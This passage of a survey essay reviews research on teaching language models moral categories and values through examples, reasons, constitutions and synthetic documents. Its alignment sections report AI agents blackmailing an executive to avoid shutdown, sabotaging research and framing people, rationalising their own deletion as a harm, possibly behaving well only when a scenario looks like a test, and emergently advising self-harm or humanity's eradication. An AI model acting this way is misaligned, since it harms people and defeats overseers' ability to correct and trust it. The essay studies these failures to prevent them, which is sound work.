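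Zha and colleagues then improved the rules over eight rounds. In each round, they ran the rules on labelled cases and sorted the errors according to whether a rule was missing, a rule was wrong or two rules conflicted. They made one correction for each cause and kept it only if no previously correct case became wrong. On 993 appeals, the corrected rules raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 43.8% with a minimal prompt to 69.8%, which is below the 74.6% it would have scored by approving every appeal. A conventional program based on the same rules scored 79.6%, although it had 22 more days of engineering.

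The results were different on another set of 139 cases, where Opus without the rules scored 82.7% and the program 74.1%. The evidence for written rules is therefore mixed, but labelled cases can still help people find and correct incomplete rules, even without training a model on the cases.

Putting examples in the prompt fills such gaps less reliably. In *LAMUS* (2026), which classifies sentences from American court opinions by their role in the argument, adding examples to the prompt lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 12% to 17%, and fine-tuning gave the best results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B did no better with 15 examples in its prompt, while Vaddi's models improved by about one point on average with three. Court opinions are long, so including a few in the prompt may distract a model more than it helps.

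Lawma's results also favour combining written definitions with examples. Lawma 8B and the prompted models all received descriptions of each category that followed the database's own definitions. The nine-point gap between Lawma 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore some evidence that examples add to a written definition, though the models also differed in other ways.

For a category such as hearsay, a sensible design would include the current rule in every training case and again in the prompt when the model is in use. Some cases should appear twice with different rules. Ray's remark to his neighbour would carry the label "hearsay" under the old federal text and "not hearsay" under the new one. In these contrast pairs the rule changes and the facts stay the same, so a model that had memorised one answer would get the other wrong. If the model also handles versions of the rule that were absent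 from its training data, the developer may be able to deal with the next amendment by changing only the prompt.

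## Answers alone, or answers with reasons

Each of the six promise cases came with a reason for its label, but the reason was meant only for the annotators, just as PALMS did not show the model its outlines. A developer could instead put the reason in the training answer. For the second case about Dana's lift, the answer would be "'Might' leaves the narrator free to stay at home, so there was no promise to break", followed by the label "no breach". Whether this is worth the extra writing depends on what the model is for. Reasons have done little to improve how accurately models sort texts into moral categories, but they seem to affect a model's behaviour a good deal when it has to act.

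### Reasons and the accuracy of labels

Adding a reason changes what the loss measures. Suppose the label takes two tokens and the reason 40. Each label token then has a weight of 1/42 in the loss instead of 1/2, and the model can lower its loss considerably by learning how the annotators phrase their explanations. If the reason comes before the label, the model predicts the label from the case and the reason together, so a bad reason can lead to a wrong label. If the reason comes after, it can't affect the label in that answer, although training on it still changes the model's parameters.

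Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, compared several versions of Mistral 7B, using 10,000 cases from Social Chemistry and MIC, a collection of prompts and replies with moral annotations. One version learned to give its judgement straight away. Others learned to first name the moral foundation, state a rule of thumb such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs", or do both. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how much the wording of the judgement overlaps with the annotators' wording.

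| What the model writes before its judgement | Social Chemistry | MIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| Moral foundation | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 |
| Both | 0.463 | 0.306 |

Naming the category helped on both collections, while the rule of thumb helped on only one and added nothing once the model had named the category. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules made training harder because they are much longer than the judgements, which fits the arithmetic above. Word overlap is a crude measure, though. "It's wrong" and "you shouldn't" share no words, so some of the gains may be in phrasing rather than moral judgement.

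Asking for reasons in a prompt has not helped much either. When Chen and colleagues had models explain themselves before labelling moral foundations, the scores did not improve significantly. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on ETHICS from 94.6% to 94.8% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 93.7% to 91.6%. ETHICS mostly contains cases on which annotators agreed, which may need little reasoning. Cases like the one with "might" would be a fairer test.

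A reason can also be given without adding text to the answer. In *Less Is Moral* (2026), people mark the words in a text that reveal a moral foundation. The model learns to predict which tokens they marked and gives those tokens more weight when it classifies the text.

### Correct conduct and the reasons for it

Most of the evidence for giving reasons concerns conduct. Anthropic tests its models in staged dilemmas where the model acts as a company's agent and could reach its goal unethically. In one, the model reads in the company's emails that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4, which they used for most of their training experiments, made the misaligned choice 22% of the time on average across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research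 and framing someone for a crime.

They first tried training on correct answers. Claude wrote tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests. A language model judge then selected about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, worked even worse.

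Kutasov and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt while Claude was generating the responses, and deleted it before training. In the best version, they told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules, voice objections to unjust ones and leave the final decision to humans.

The assistant refuses the unethical option with or without this instruction, but its responses differ. In one example without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged ships writes at length about its goals and a rival system's poor record, then rules out sabotage in a sentence. In an example with the instruction, an assistant notes that altering performance data would falsify records, calls the metric unfair and plans to raise this through proper channels.

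| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, correct conduct | About 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The improvement from 15% to 3% did not come from having more transcripts. Results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements. The reasoning here is the explanation in the reply, because the researchers had switched off the model's private thinking in all of this data.

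It is harder to say that the reasons alone made the difference, because the instruction also asked for particular values, such as transparency and deference to humans, and the responses probably expressed these more strongly. A cleaner experiment would keep the decision and the values the same and remove only the explanation.

### The six steps behind the advice data

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because the advice data hardly resemble the tests. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. In a published example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more than 10% of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The assistant declines to pick a number, since operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide that. It suggests letting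 the system take easily reversible actions automatically and requiring human approval for those that could cut off power. It also recommends first finding out why an automated response left 47,000 customers without electricity in 2019.

Kutasov and colleagues produced the data in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
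3. Have Claude draft the user's message. They used Sonnet 4 because the larger Opus 4 behaved worse in the test dilemmas.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it, for instance by removing background that a real user wouldn't give.
5. Generate a response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to match it as closely as possible.

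Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misaligned choices to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, so training on the unrevised answers was barely better than no training. Step 5 already included an instruction to follow the constitution, but that wasn't enough to produce useful training data. The rewrite in step 6 may have changed what the assistant recommended as well as why, so this result is stronger evidence for careful editing than for including reasons. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which describes similar work on Gemini 3 Flash, also recommends reserving the best available model for critique and rewriting.

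On an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also behaved better overall than the one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

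Practice in explaining what someone else should do improved the model's own conduct here, which partly answers the worry that a model may label an act correctly and still commit it. But explanations don't guarantee good conduct. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply.

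### Training on documents about the values

Claude's alignment starts with synthetic document training, which can also give the model reasons before it sees any example conversations. The model trains on the documents as ordinary text, with the loss computed on every token. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide them into several thousand subtypes. Claude then drafted documents of each subtype, a fresh copy of the model rewrote them, and a final filter removed those that didn't fit the constitution.

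They believe that the misconduct came largely from the original training text, in which science fiction often shows AI systems behaving badly, and that Claude followed this pattern in situations its safety training didn't cover. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, training on new stories about well-behaved AI should weaken the pattern. Training on 14 million tokens of such stories did lower the rate of misaligned choices, although the stories didn't involve blackmail or any other situation in the tests. The effect grew with the amount of text, up to about 350 million tokens.

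To test whether the document format mattered, the researchers turned the same material into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values. Models trained on the documents learned the contents of the constitution better and made up fewer details about it. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. But the models trained on documents gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had learned some of the material only as facts about a character.

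Google DeepMind had the same problem with Gemini. The first models it trained on documents could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. After it revised the data extensively, training on documents improved scores on most of its four alignment tests, while training on example conversations improved scores on all four.

### Model Spec Midtraining

Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program combined the two kinds of data in a method they call Model Spec Midtraining (2026). A model spec is another name for a constitution. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the model first trains on memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies that discuss the spec, and then on example conversations.

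Li's team demonstrated the idea by training two copies of a model on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. Beforehand, the team had given one copy documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and had given the other copy documents that attributed them to a concern for affordability. After training on the examples, the first copy leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, and the second towards accessible products in art and fashion. The examples fit both explanations, and the documents influenced which one the model applied to new subjects.

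The main experiment used dilemmas in which an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) later retested the released models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and found similar rates of misconduct, shown here in brackets.

| Model | No alignment training | Examples with reasoning | Documents, then examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54% (51%) | 14% (14%) | 7% (11%) |
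| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% (67%) | 48% (48%) | 5% (3%) |

Both fine-tuned versions were trained on examples that contained reasoning, so the difference between the last two columns shows what the documents added. The documents helped Qwen2.5 a great deal, but Qwen3 gained only about three percentage points in the new measurements.

Li's team also found that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together. Specs that explained the values behind their rules worked better than lists of rules. Models with only rules sometimes twisted them to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. Concrete guidance also worked better than a general principle such as behaving like an ethical human.

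The cheese result has held up less well. Baines and colleagues repeated it on six models and checked whether the documents changed what the models learned from the examples, or simply made them more pro-American or thrifty by themselves. If *T* is the strength of the trait, the quantity of interest is

*T*(both) − *T*(examples only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

which is above zero only if the two kinds of data do more together than the sum of their separate effects. Of twelve results (six models with two values each), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Documents can evidently shape how a model reads later examples, but a developer can't count on it.

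### Whether taught values survive later training

Commercial models go through more training after they have learned their values, and results differ widely on how much of those values remains afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

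Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied the effect of later training unrelated to the value. They chose compassion for animals because developers rarely train for it, which makes its effects easier to trace. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on around 2,500 documents that presented concern for animal welfare as a normal part of competent work, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both then went through ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated instructions. A language model graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about animals.

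| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents had lost its large lead after 5,000 unrelated examples. Most of the lead disappeared within the first 2,500, and the model trained on answers then caught up, perhaps because more practice with instructions made it better at answering questions in general. The documents contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the answers, so even the initial lead is hard to interpret. The experiment also provides little evidence about reasons, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately left ethical arguments out of the documents and relied on repeated associations between compassion and good results.

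One difference did remain significant after ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion for humans, whom the documents never mentioned, than models trained on documents about urban density.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a similar loss on a larger scale. OpenAI trained a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI system acts well, and then on reasoning tasks such as maths and coding. The model still did better than one that had skipped the scenarios on multiple-choice questions close to them, but it did no better in tests where it acted as an agent. On one benchmark, a model trained on stories of AI behaving badly did better than the one trained on good behaviour. The result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because OpenAI used no safety training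 in either the examples or the reinforcement learning, and its documents were fictional scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) rather than explanations of a constitution.

Later examples that conflict with the value do the most damage. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost favoured the same crew. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. In ordinary conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

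When the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the larger model followed the other two just 53% of the time with the documents, compared with 19% without them. When Baines and colleagues switched from supervised examples to reinforcement learning, a model trained on the charter often discussed its rules, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

The same group repeated Model Spec Midtraining with some examples that contradicted the spec. When 2% of the examples did so, Qwen2.5's rate of misconduct rose from 6% to 31% if it had trained on the documents and from 44% to 65% if it had not, so the documents gave partial protection. When 20% did, even the model that had trained on the documents returned to 67%, its rate before any alignment training.

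The order of training probably explains some of these differences. In this comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a finished assistant, while Anthropic started from a base model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that training a finished model on documents makes its preferences less coherent, but that beliefs taught to the base model can be transferred to later versions with less damage. Google DeepMind also had more success when it started from a model without assistant training.

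Lasting change can come from reinforcement learning as well as from documents. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios produced gains that spread beyond the training subjects and held up under adversarial pressure. Whatever the method, a developer should measure the result after the final stage of training and check earlier data for examples that teach the opposite.

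### Machine-written data and the developer's own tests

A model wrote most of the text used to teach Claude its human-written constitution. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. One risk is that the writing model's habits pass into the data. For example, Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and generated examples that each looked reasonable. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". The researchers now have a language model search each dataset for recurring patterns that nobody would notice in a single example.

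Which model writes the documents also seems to matter. Using identical templates, Brazilek and Tidmarsh got a compassion score of 46.7% with documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with those by Grok-4-Fast. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the answers, and may have favoured those that resembled its own writing.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a longer-term worry, that capable models will recognise such documents as fabricated and come to distrust their developers. A reply in its discussion cites a 2025 study in which the reliability of a document's supposed source made little difference to what models learned, and suggests telling the model that the stories are synthetic. The worry remains speculative, but telling the model would take little effort.

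Anthropic also built the tests on which its training improved scores. By May 2026 every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had avoided blackmail in all runs of the test, but Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas, so their scores are not evidence that they behave well in new situations. The later models' scores are better evidence because Anthropic dropped those dilemmas from their training. Google DeepMind's results add some support from another company, including on a test where a simulated client tries to get an AI therapist to confirm delusions. Baines and colleagues, who work for neither company, confirmed the scores of Li's models, though on the same kind of dilemma.

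A model might also behave well because something in the scenario suggests a test. OpenAI says training on documents about alignment might have this effect, but did not control for it. Kutasov and colleagues point out that their models finished their original training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have remembered it, but they could still notice that a situation looks staged. Google DeepMind's automated auditor checks its conversations for realism to reduce this problem. A developer could also run each dilemma in a plausible version and an obviously artificial one. If training improves conduct only in the artificial version, the model has probably learned to recognise tests.

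### Counting examples when the answers differ

Given these results, the number of examples is even less informative on its own. Two sets of about 8,000 transcripts, both showing correct conduct in similar dilemmas, lowered misaligned choices by roughly 7 and 19 percentage points. The advice data lowered them by 3 points before the final rewrite and by 21 after it. If the published conversation about the power grid is of typical length, the 3 million tokens amount to only about 2,500 conversations. Li's team reports that models needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations after training on documents, although that figure doesn't count the documents themselves.

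A learning curve therefore holds only for one way of writing the answers. The other values a model picks up also vary with how the answers are written, and *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) measured this across 66 values. For the promise labels, suppose that an answer with a careful reason costs three times as much as a bare label. For the same money, the developer can then compare 450 cases with reasons against 1,350 without. The 1,350 bare labels may well work better if the model only has to sort texts. If it also has to decide whether to keep its own promises, the comparison should include dilemmas in which breaking a promise would help it reach its goal, and the 450 cases with reasons are more likely to work better on those.

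## Testing whether the distinction was learned

A model that labels the case about Dana's lift correctly may have learned what a promise is, or only that "I told Dana I would" often comes before "breach". A developer can't tell which from more cases of the same sort, and has to vary the cases in ways that would expose a shortcut. The table lists six tests that use the promise labels, in rough order of difficulty.

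| Test | What changes | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen cases | New cases by the same writers | The model is right about the borrowed drill it trained on but wrong about a borrowed ladder. |
| Rewording | The words, but not the facts | "I told Dana I would drive her" gets "breach", and "Dana had my word that she'd get a lift" gets "no breach". |
| Contrast pairs | One detail that changes the label | The label is the same whether the brother or the wife extends the loan. |
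| Added context | Further facts, some relevant and some not | An emergency doesn't excuse the narrator, or a remark about the weather does. |
| New domain | The source or kind of text | The model handles short stories but misses a broken delivery date in a supplier's emails. |
| Conduct | The model has to act | The model labels breaches correctly, then breaks a promise to a customer to meet a sales target. |

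### Unseen cases, rewording and contrast pairs

Many published scores, including Delphi's 92.8% on Norm Bank, come from unseen cases drawn from the same source as the training data. If accuracy is much lower on the unseen cases than on the training cases, the model has memorised the training cases. A good score rules out memorisation, but the model could still be using shortcuts, because the unseen cases share the topics and phrasing of the training cases.

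Rewording a case tests whether the model's label depends on phrasing. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put each dilemma to a model using three forms of question, with the two possible actions in either order, and repeated every version ten times. They averaged the 60 answers so that a preference for whichever action came first would cancel out. A developer should also count the cases that get the correct label in every version. If a case has five wordings and a model labels each correctly 90% of the time, with errors falling at random, it will get all five right only 59% of the time.

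Contrast pairs reveal whether a model ignores the detail that matters. A model that ignores it gives both cases in a pair the same label, so it gets half the cases right but never a whole pair. A developer should therefore give credit only when both labels are right, as parts of ETHICS do. Delphi could often separate cases that share their main word. It labels hitting the brakes "okay", hitting the hay (going to bed) "good" and hitting the wall "bad", but these are selected examples rather than a score.

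### Added context

To test Delphi on longer cases, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. For instance, "ignoring a phone call" becomes "ignoring my boss's phone call during working hours", and a third version adds the excuse of being in a meeting. Delphi was 16.1% more accurate than GPT-3 on these situations. When added context changed people's judgement, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, but it matched the size of the change in only 74.5% of cases.

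The size of the model's shift matters when a catalogue has neighbouring labels. "Excused breach" and "no breach" are both milder than "breach", so a model could shift in the right direction every time and still confuse the two.

Members of the public tested Delphi more harshly than its developers did. The AI Weirdness blog post *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?* describes what happened when people tried the 2021 demo. Adding "if I really want to" led Delphi to rate many kinds of crime as acceptable, including murder. Adding "without apologizing" led it to rate walking through a door or sitting in a chair as rude. Neither phrase should change the verdict, but both often appear in text where people excuse or criticise an act.

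The 100% result and these failures can both be true because they involve different contexts and probably different versions of Delphi. A fair test needs both relevant and irrelevant additions. For the promise labels, half the additions could be relevant facts, such as an ambulance or a release from the promise, and half could be phrases that should not change the label, such as "on a Tuesday" or "because I felt like it".

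Unusual combinations also caused errors. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of query on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make. Their repair, the hybrid system with Gert's rules described earlier, works as follows:

1. GPT-3 paraphrases the event, and a parser splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi judges the whole event, each paraphrase and each part.
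3. A separate model infers likely causes and effects, and the system uses these to check whether the event breaks a rule such as "do not kill".
4. The system marks every pair of judgements that contradict each other, and a solver works out which to discard to leave the most consistent set.

The system judges "achieve a greater good" positive on its own, but its final judgement of mass genocide in the name of a greater good is negative. A person can inspect the graph to see which judgements the solver discarded. But because the system improves accuracy only modestly, this correction is better evidence that such errors can be traced than that rules remove them.

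Newer models also respond to context, but not always as people do. Sauter and Schirmer took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks one of Gert's rules, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then made up to three changes to each: they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. The measure is

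shift = *p*(break the rule | changed case) − *p*(break the rule | original case)

Across 22 models, most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Stated benefits produced the largest shift in most models, but in a survey of 132 people, family produced the largest shift (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3).

Agreement with people on the original cases didn't guarantee similar shifts in judgment. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original cases, but its shifts had a correlation of only 0.28 with people's when family was involved. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on just 35%, yet its shifts correlated with people's at 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering. The survey covered only 20 scenarios, so a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, and most of the published correlations don't.

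A developer who wants the model to predict human judgments will want its labels to shift when people's judgments do, but one who wants it to apply a prescribed standard may want a promise to a stranger to count as much as one to a brother. The guidelines should state which added facts change the label, because nobody can score this test without knowing that.

### Changing only who is involved

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi's judgments about human rights changed with the social group named. They combined 38 rights, such as equal pay, with 213 social groups to get 8,094 prompts. The correct answer is always to affirm the right, so any variation between groups is an error.

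Delphi failed on 1.3% of prompts overall, or about 105, but the rate varied by group. It was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, 2.96% for continents of origin, 1.81% for countries of origin, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. The overall rate therefore understates how often Delphi fails on prompts about poor people. Delphi's answers also denied some rights to rich people, perhaps because people seldom write about wealth except to criticise it.

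The corrected answers described earlier, which brought the failure rate down to 0.7%, also covered areas outside these weak spots. About 13,000 of the 78,131 questions concerned gender, where the original Delphi had no failures on this test. Those answers could still be useful, because a model can affirm equal rights in general terms but treat people unequally in everyday cases. AI Weirdness reports that people got very different verdicts from the demo depending on the race or nationality in the prompt.

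A developer can use the same method on ordinary training cases by changing only the people's names. If the model labels a case "breach" when the person is named Dana but "excused breach" when the person is named Dmitri, it has learned something about names that the guidelines don't contain.

### Do models learn only word patterns?

Liu and colleagues argue that the central obstacle to teaching moral judgement by example is that the reason something is wrong is often not stated in the text. Advice to brush one's teeth with laundry detergent, for example, contains no morally loaded word, but it is bad because following it would harm someone. Language models learn what words mean from the words around them, which works well when the answer is in the text. But moral judgement often depends on pragmatics, the part of meaning that people infer from context, norms and likely consequences. The same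 wrong can also appear in countless forms that have few words in common. Liu and colleagues call the resulting limit on learning the "pragmatic dilemma".

The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on up to 210,000 moral examples and compared its learning curve with one for sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text is positive or negative. They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and examined how the results related to the similarity between cases. They concluded that fine-tuning improves moral judgement the same way it improves performance on tasks about surface meaning, by extending known answers to similar cases.

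The evidence supports only a weaker form of the argument. The gap between the moral and sentiment curves could come from noisier labels, since people disagree more about morals than about whether a film review is favourable. Any learner, including a person, would be expected to do better on cases that resemble its training data, so better results on those cases don't prove that the model relies only on resemblance. Contrast pairs would be a more direct test. A model that relied only on similar wording should fail nearly all of them, and Delphi's success at following changes of context suggests that even an older model could do better than that. The models tested were also small, whereas today's assistants can easily explain what detergent does to a person who swallows it.

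Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the idea more practical support in a follow-up, *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*. They had a DeepSeek model write out the missing steps for each training case: the action, its consequence, the moral foundation involved and the speaker's attitude. They then trained smaller models on these explanations and had them decide whether a reply was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The table gives accuracy with 10,000 training examples, for the version in which the models also had to work out the moral foundation.

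| Model | Label only | General step-by-step reasoning | The four stated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 49.8% | 65.2% | 71.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 20.5% | 65.3% | 74.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 62.8% | 72.0% |

The label-only column is hard to trust. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33%, so a fine-tuned model that scores 20.5% probably has a fault in its training or answer format. The comparison with general reasoning is fairer, and there the stated steps raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. Using all 23,500 available examples instead of 5,000 raised or lowered accuracy by less than two points.

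This result suggests that examples work better when they state the consequence that makes an act wrong, and that adding more cases that omit the consequence may help little. The test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so the result doesn't show that the models can handle new kinds of text. The researchers also kept only the 26% of cases on which every annotator agreed.

### New domains and conduct

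A new-domain test uses texts from a source the model wasn't trained on, so the model can't rely on familiarity with the source. GPT-4o-mini struggled on this kind of test after fine-tuning on moral foundations. A model that fails often seems to apply the habits of the annotators of its training data to texts those habits don't fit.

Rewarding the reasoning along with the answer may help. *MoralReason* used reinforcement learning to reward a model for making the decision a moral theory recommends and for reasoning in that theory's terms. On scenarios outside the training distribution, a normalised score for agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results, and by 0.450 for deontology, which judges them by duties. This suggests that moral training can extend beyond familiar cases, although a named theory gives a model much more to work from than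 a private rule about the word "might".

Conduct is the hardest test because the model has to notice the category without being asked about it and then let it affect a decision. Anthropic's blackmail dilemmas test this for Claude. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, argues that language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, so a high score on labelling is weak evidence about what a model will do.

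A model that labels well can improve conduct indirectly by choosing among another model's outputs. Jiang and colleagues had Delphi pick the most positive continuations from a story-writing model. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher on traits such as care and fairness than stories from the strongest alternatives, with no loss in writing quality. The story-writing model itself was unchanged, so the improvement depended on Delphi.

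### Effects on values nobody trained

The tests described so far concern the category in the training data, but training on one value can also change how a model handles others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* measured these side effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

For each value, the researchers generated 5,000 prompts and kept only answers that fitted that value. They fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. For 49 of the values, they also trained models on 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions, and used a language model to score how well each choice fitted each value.

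Let *a* be the average score for some other value before training and *a*′ the score afterwards. The transfer score is

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if the score rises or stays the same

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* if it falls

Suppose training on honesty raises the score for kindness from 0.40 to 0.55. The possible rise was 0.60, so *G* is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. If the score instead fell to 0.30, out of a possible fall of 0.40, *G* would be −0.10/0.40 = −0.25. A *G* of 1 would mean the model now always acts on kindness, and −1 would mean it never does.

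The scaling makes different starting points comparable, but it can make small changes look large. For example, a rise from 0.90 to 0.925 also gives a score of 0.25. Because the scenarios force a choice between two values, a negative score can mean that the model now puts another value first, not that it would disregard the original value when nothing competed with it.

Developers would like to predict these effects before training. Comparing written descriptions of two values hardly helped, since their similarity had a correlation of 0.05 with the transfer score. Comparing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, worked better. For each value, the researchers calculated the average difference between activations for answers that support it and answers that oppose it. This average is the value's direction, and the similarity between two values' directions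 had a correlation of 0.45 with the transfer score.

Predictions based on similarity could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. The method's correlation was 0.45, so it can suggest which side effects to test for, but it would miss too many to replace the tests.

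The same directions were useful for choosing values that work together. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message that went against those values into the conversation as if the model had written it. Models returned to their values more often when the directions for those values were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no significant relation to how often models returned to them. So two values that look compatible in a catalogue may still conflict in the model.

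### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad examples in a narrow field can cause it to behave badly in unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it with bad medical or financial advice and with data in which each example looks harmless.

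*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. The cause is evidently what the examples imply about whoever is answering, rather than the code itself.

That paper has the most direct evidence for an explanation. It found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data made use of the same pattern of activations, which was present before fine-tuning. The pattern resembles a persona, a character the model can adopt. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Because the researchers could both prevent and produce the misalignment, the pattern is unlikely to be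 just a by-product of it.

This leaves open why training uses a general persona when it could teach only the narrow habit. One answer, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that the broad change is more stable and reaches a lower loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for this. They tried different learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while behaving better elsewhere. Activations from before the fine-tuning also predicted which questions would get bad answers afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes the spread to similarities between the original model's internal representations of the training data and of the affected questions.

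These accounts are reasonably compatible, since all of them explain the effect by something the model had already learned. But Domingues and colleagues point out that each is based on a different combination of data, models and training settings, so nobody has yet properly tested them against one another.

Domingues and colleagues made the measurements comparable. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items from the same field as the training data. Their score uses the same scaling as a rise in the transfer score, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

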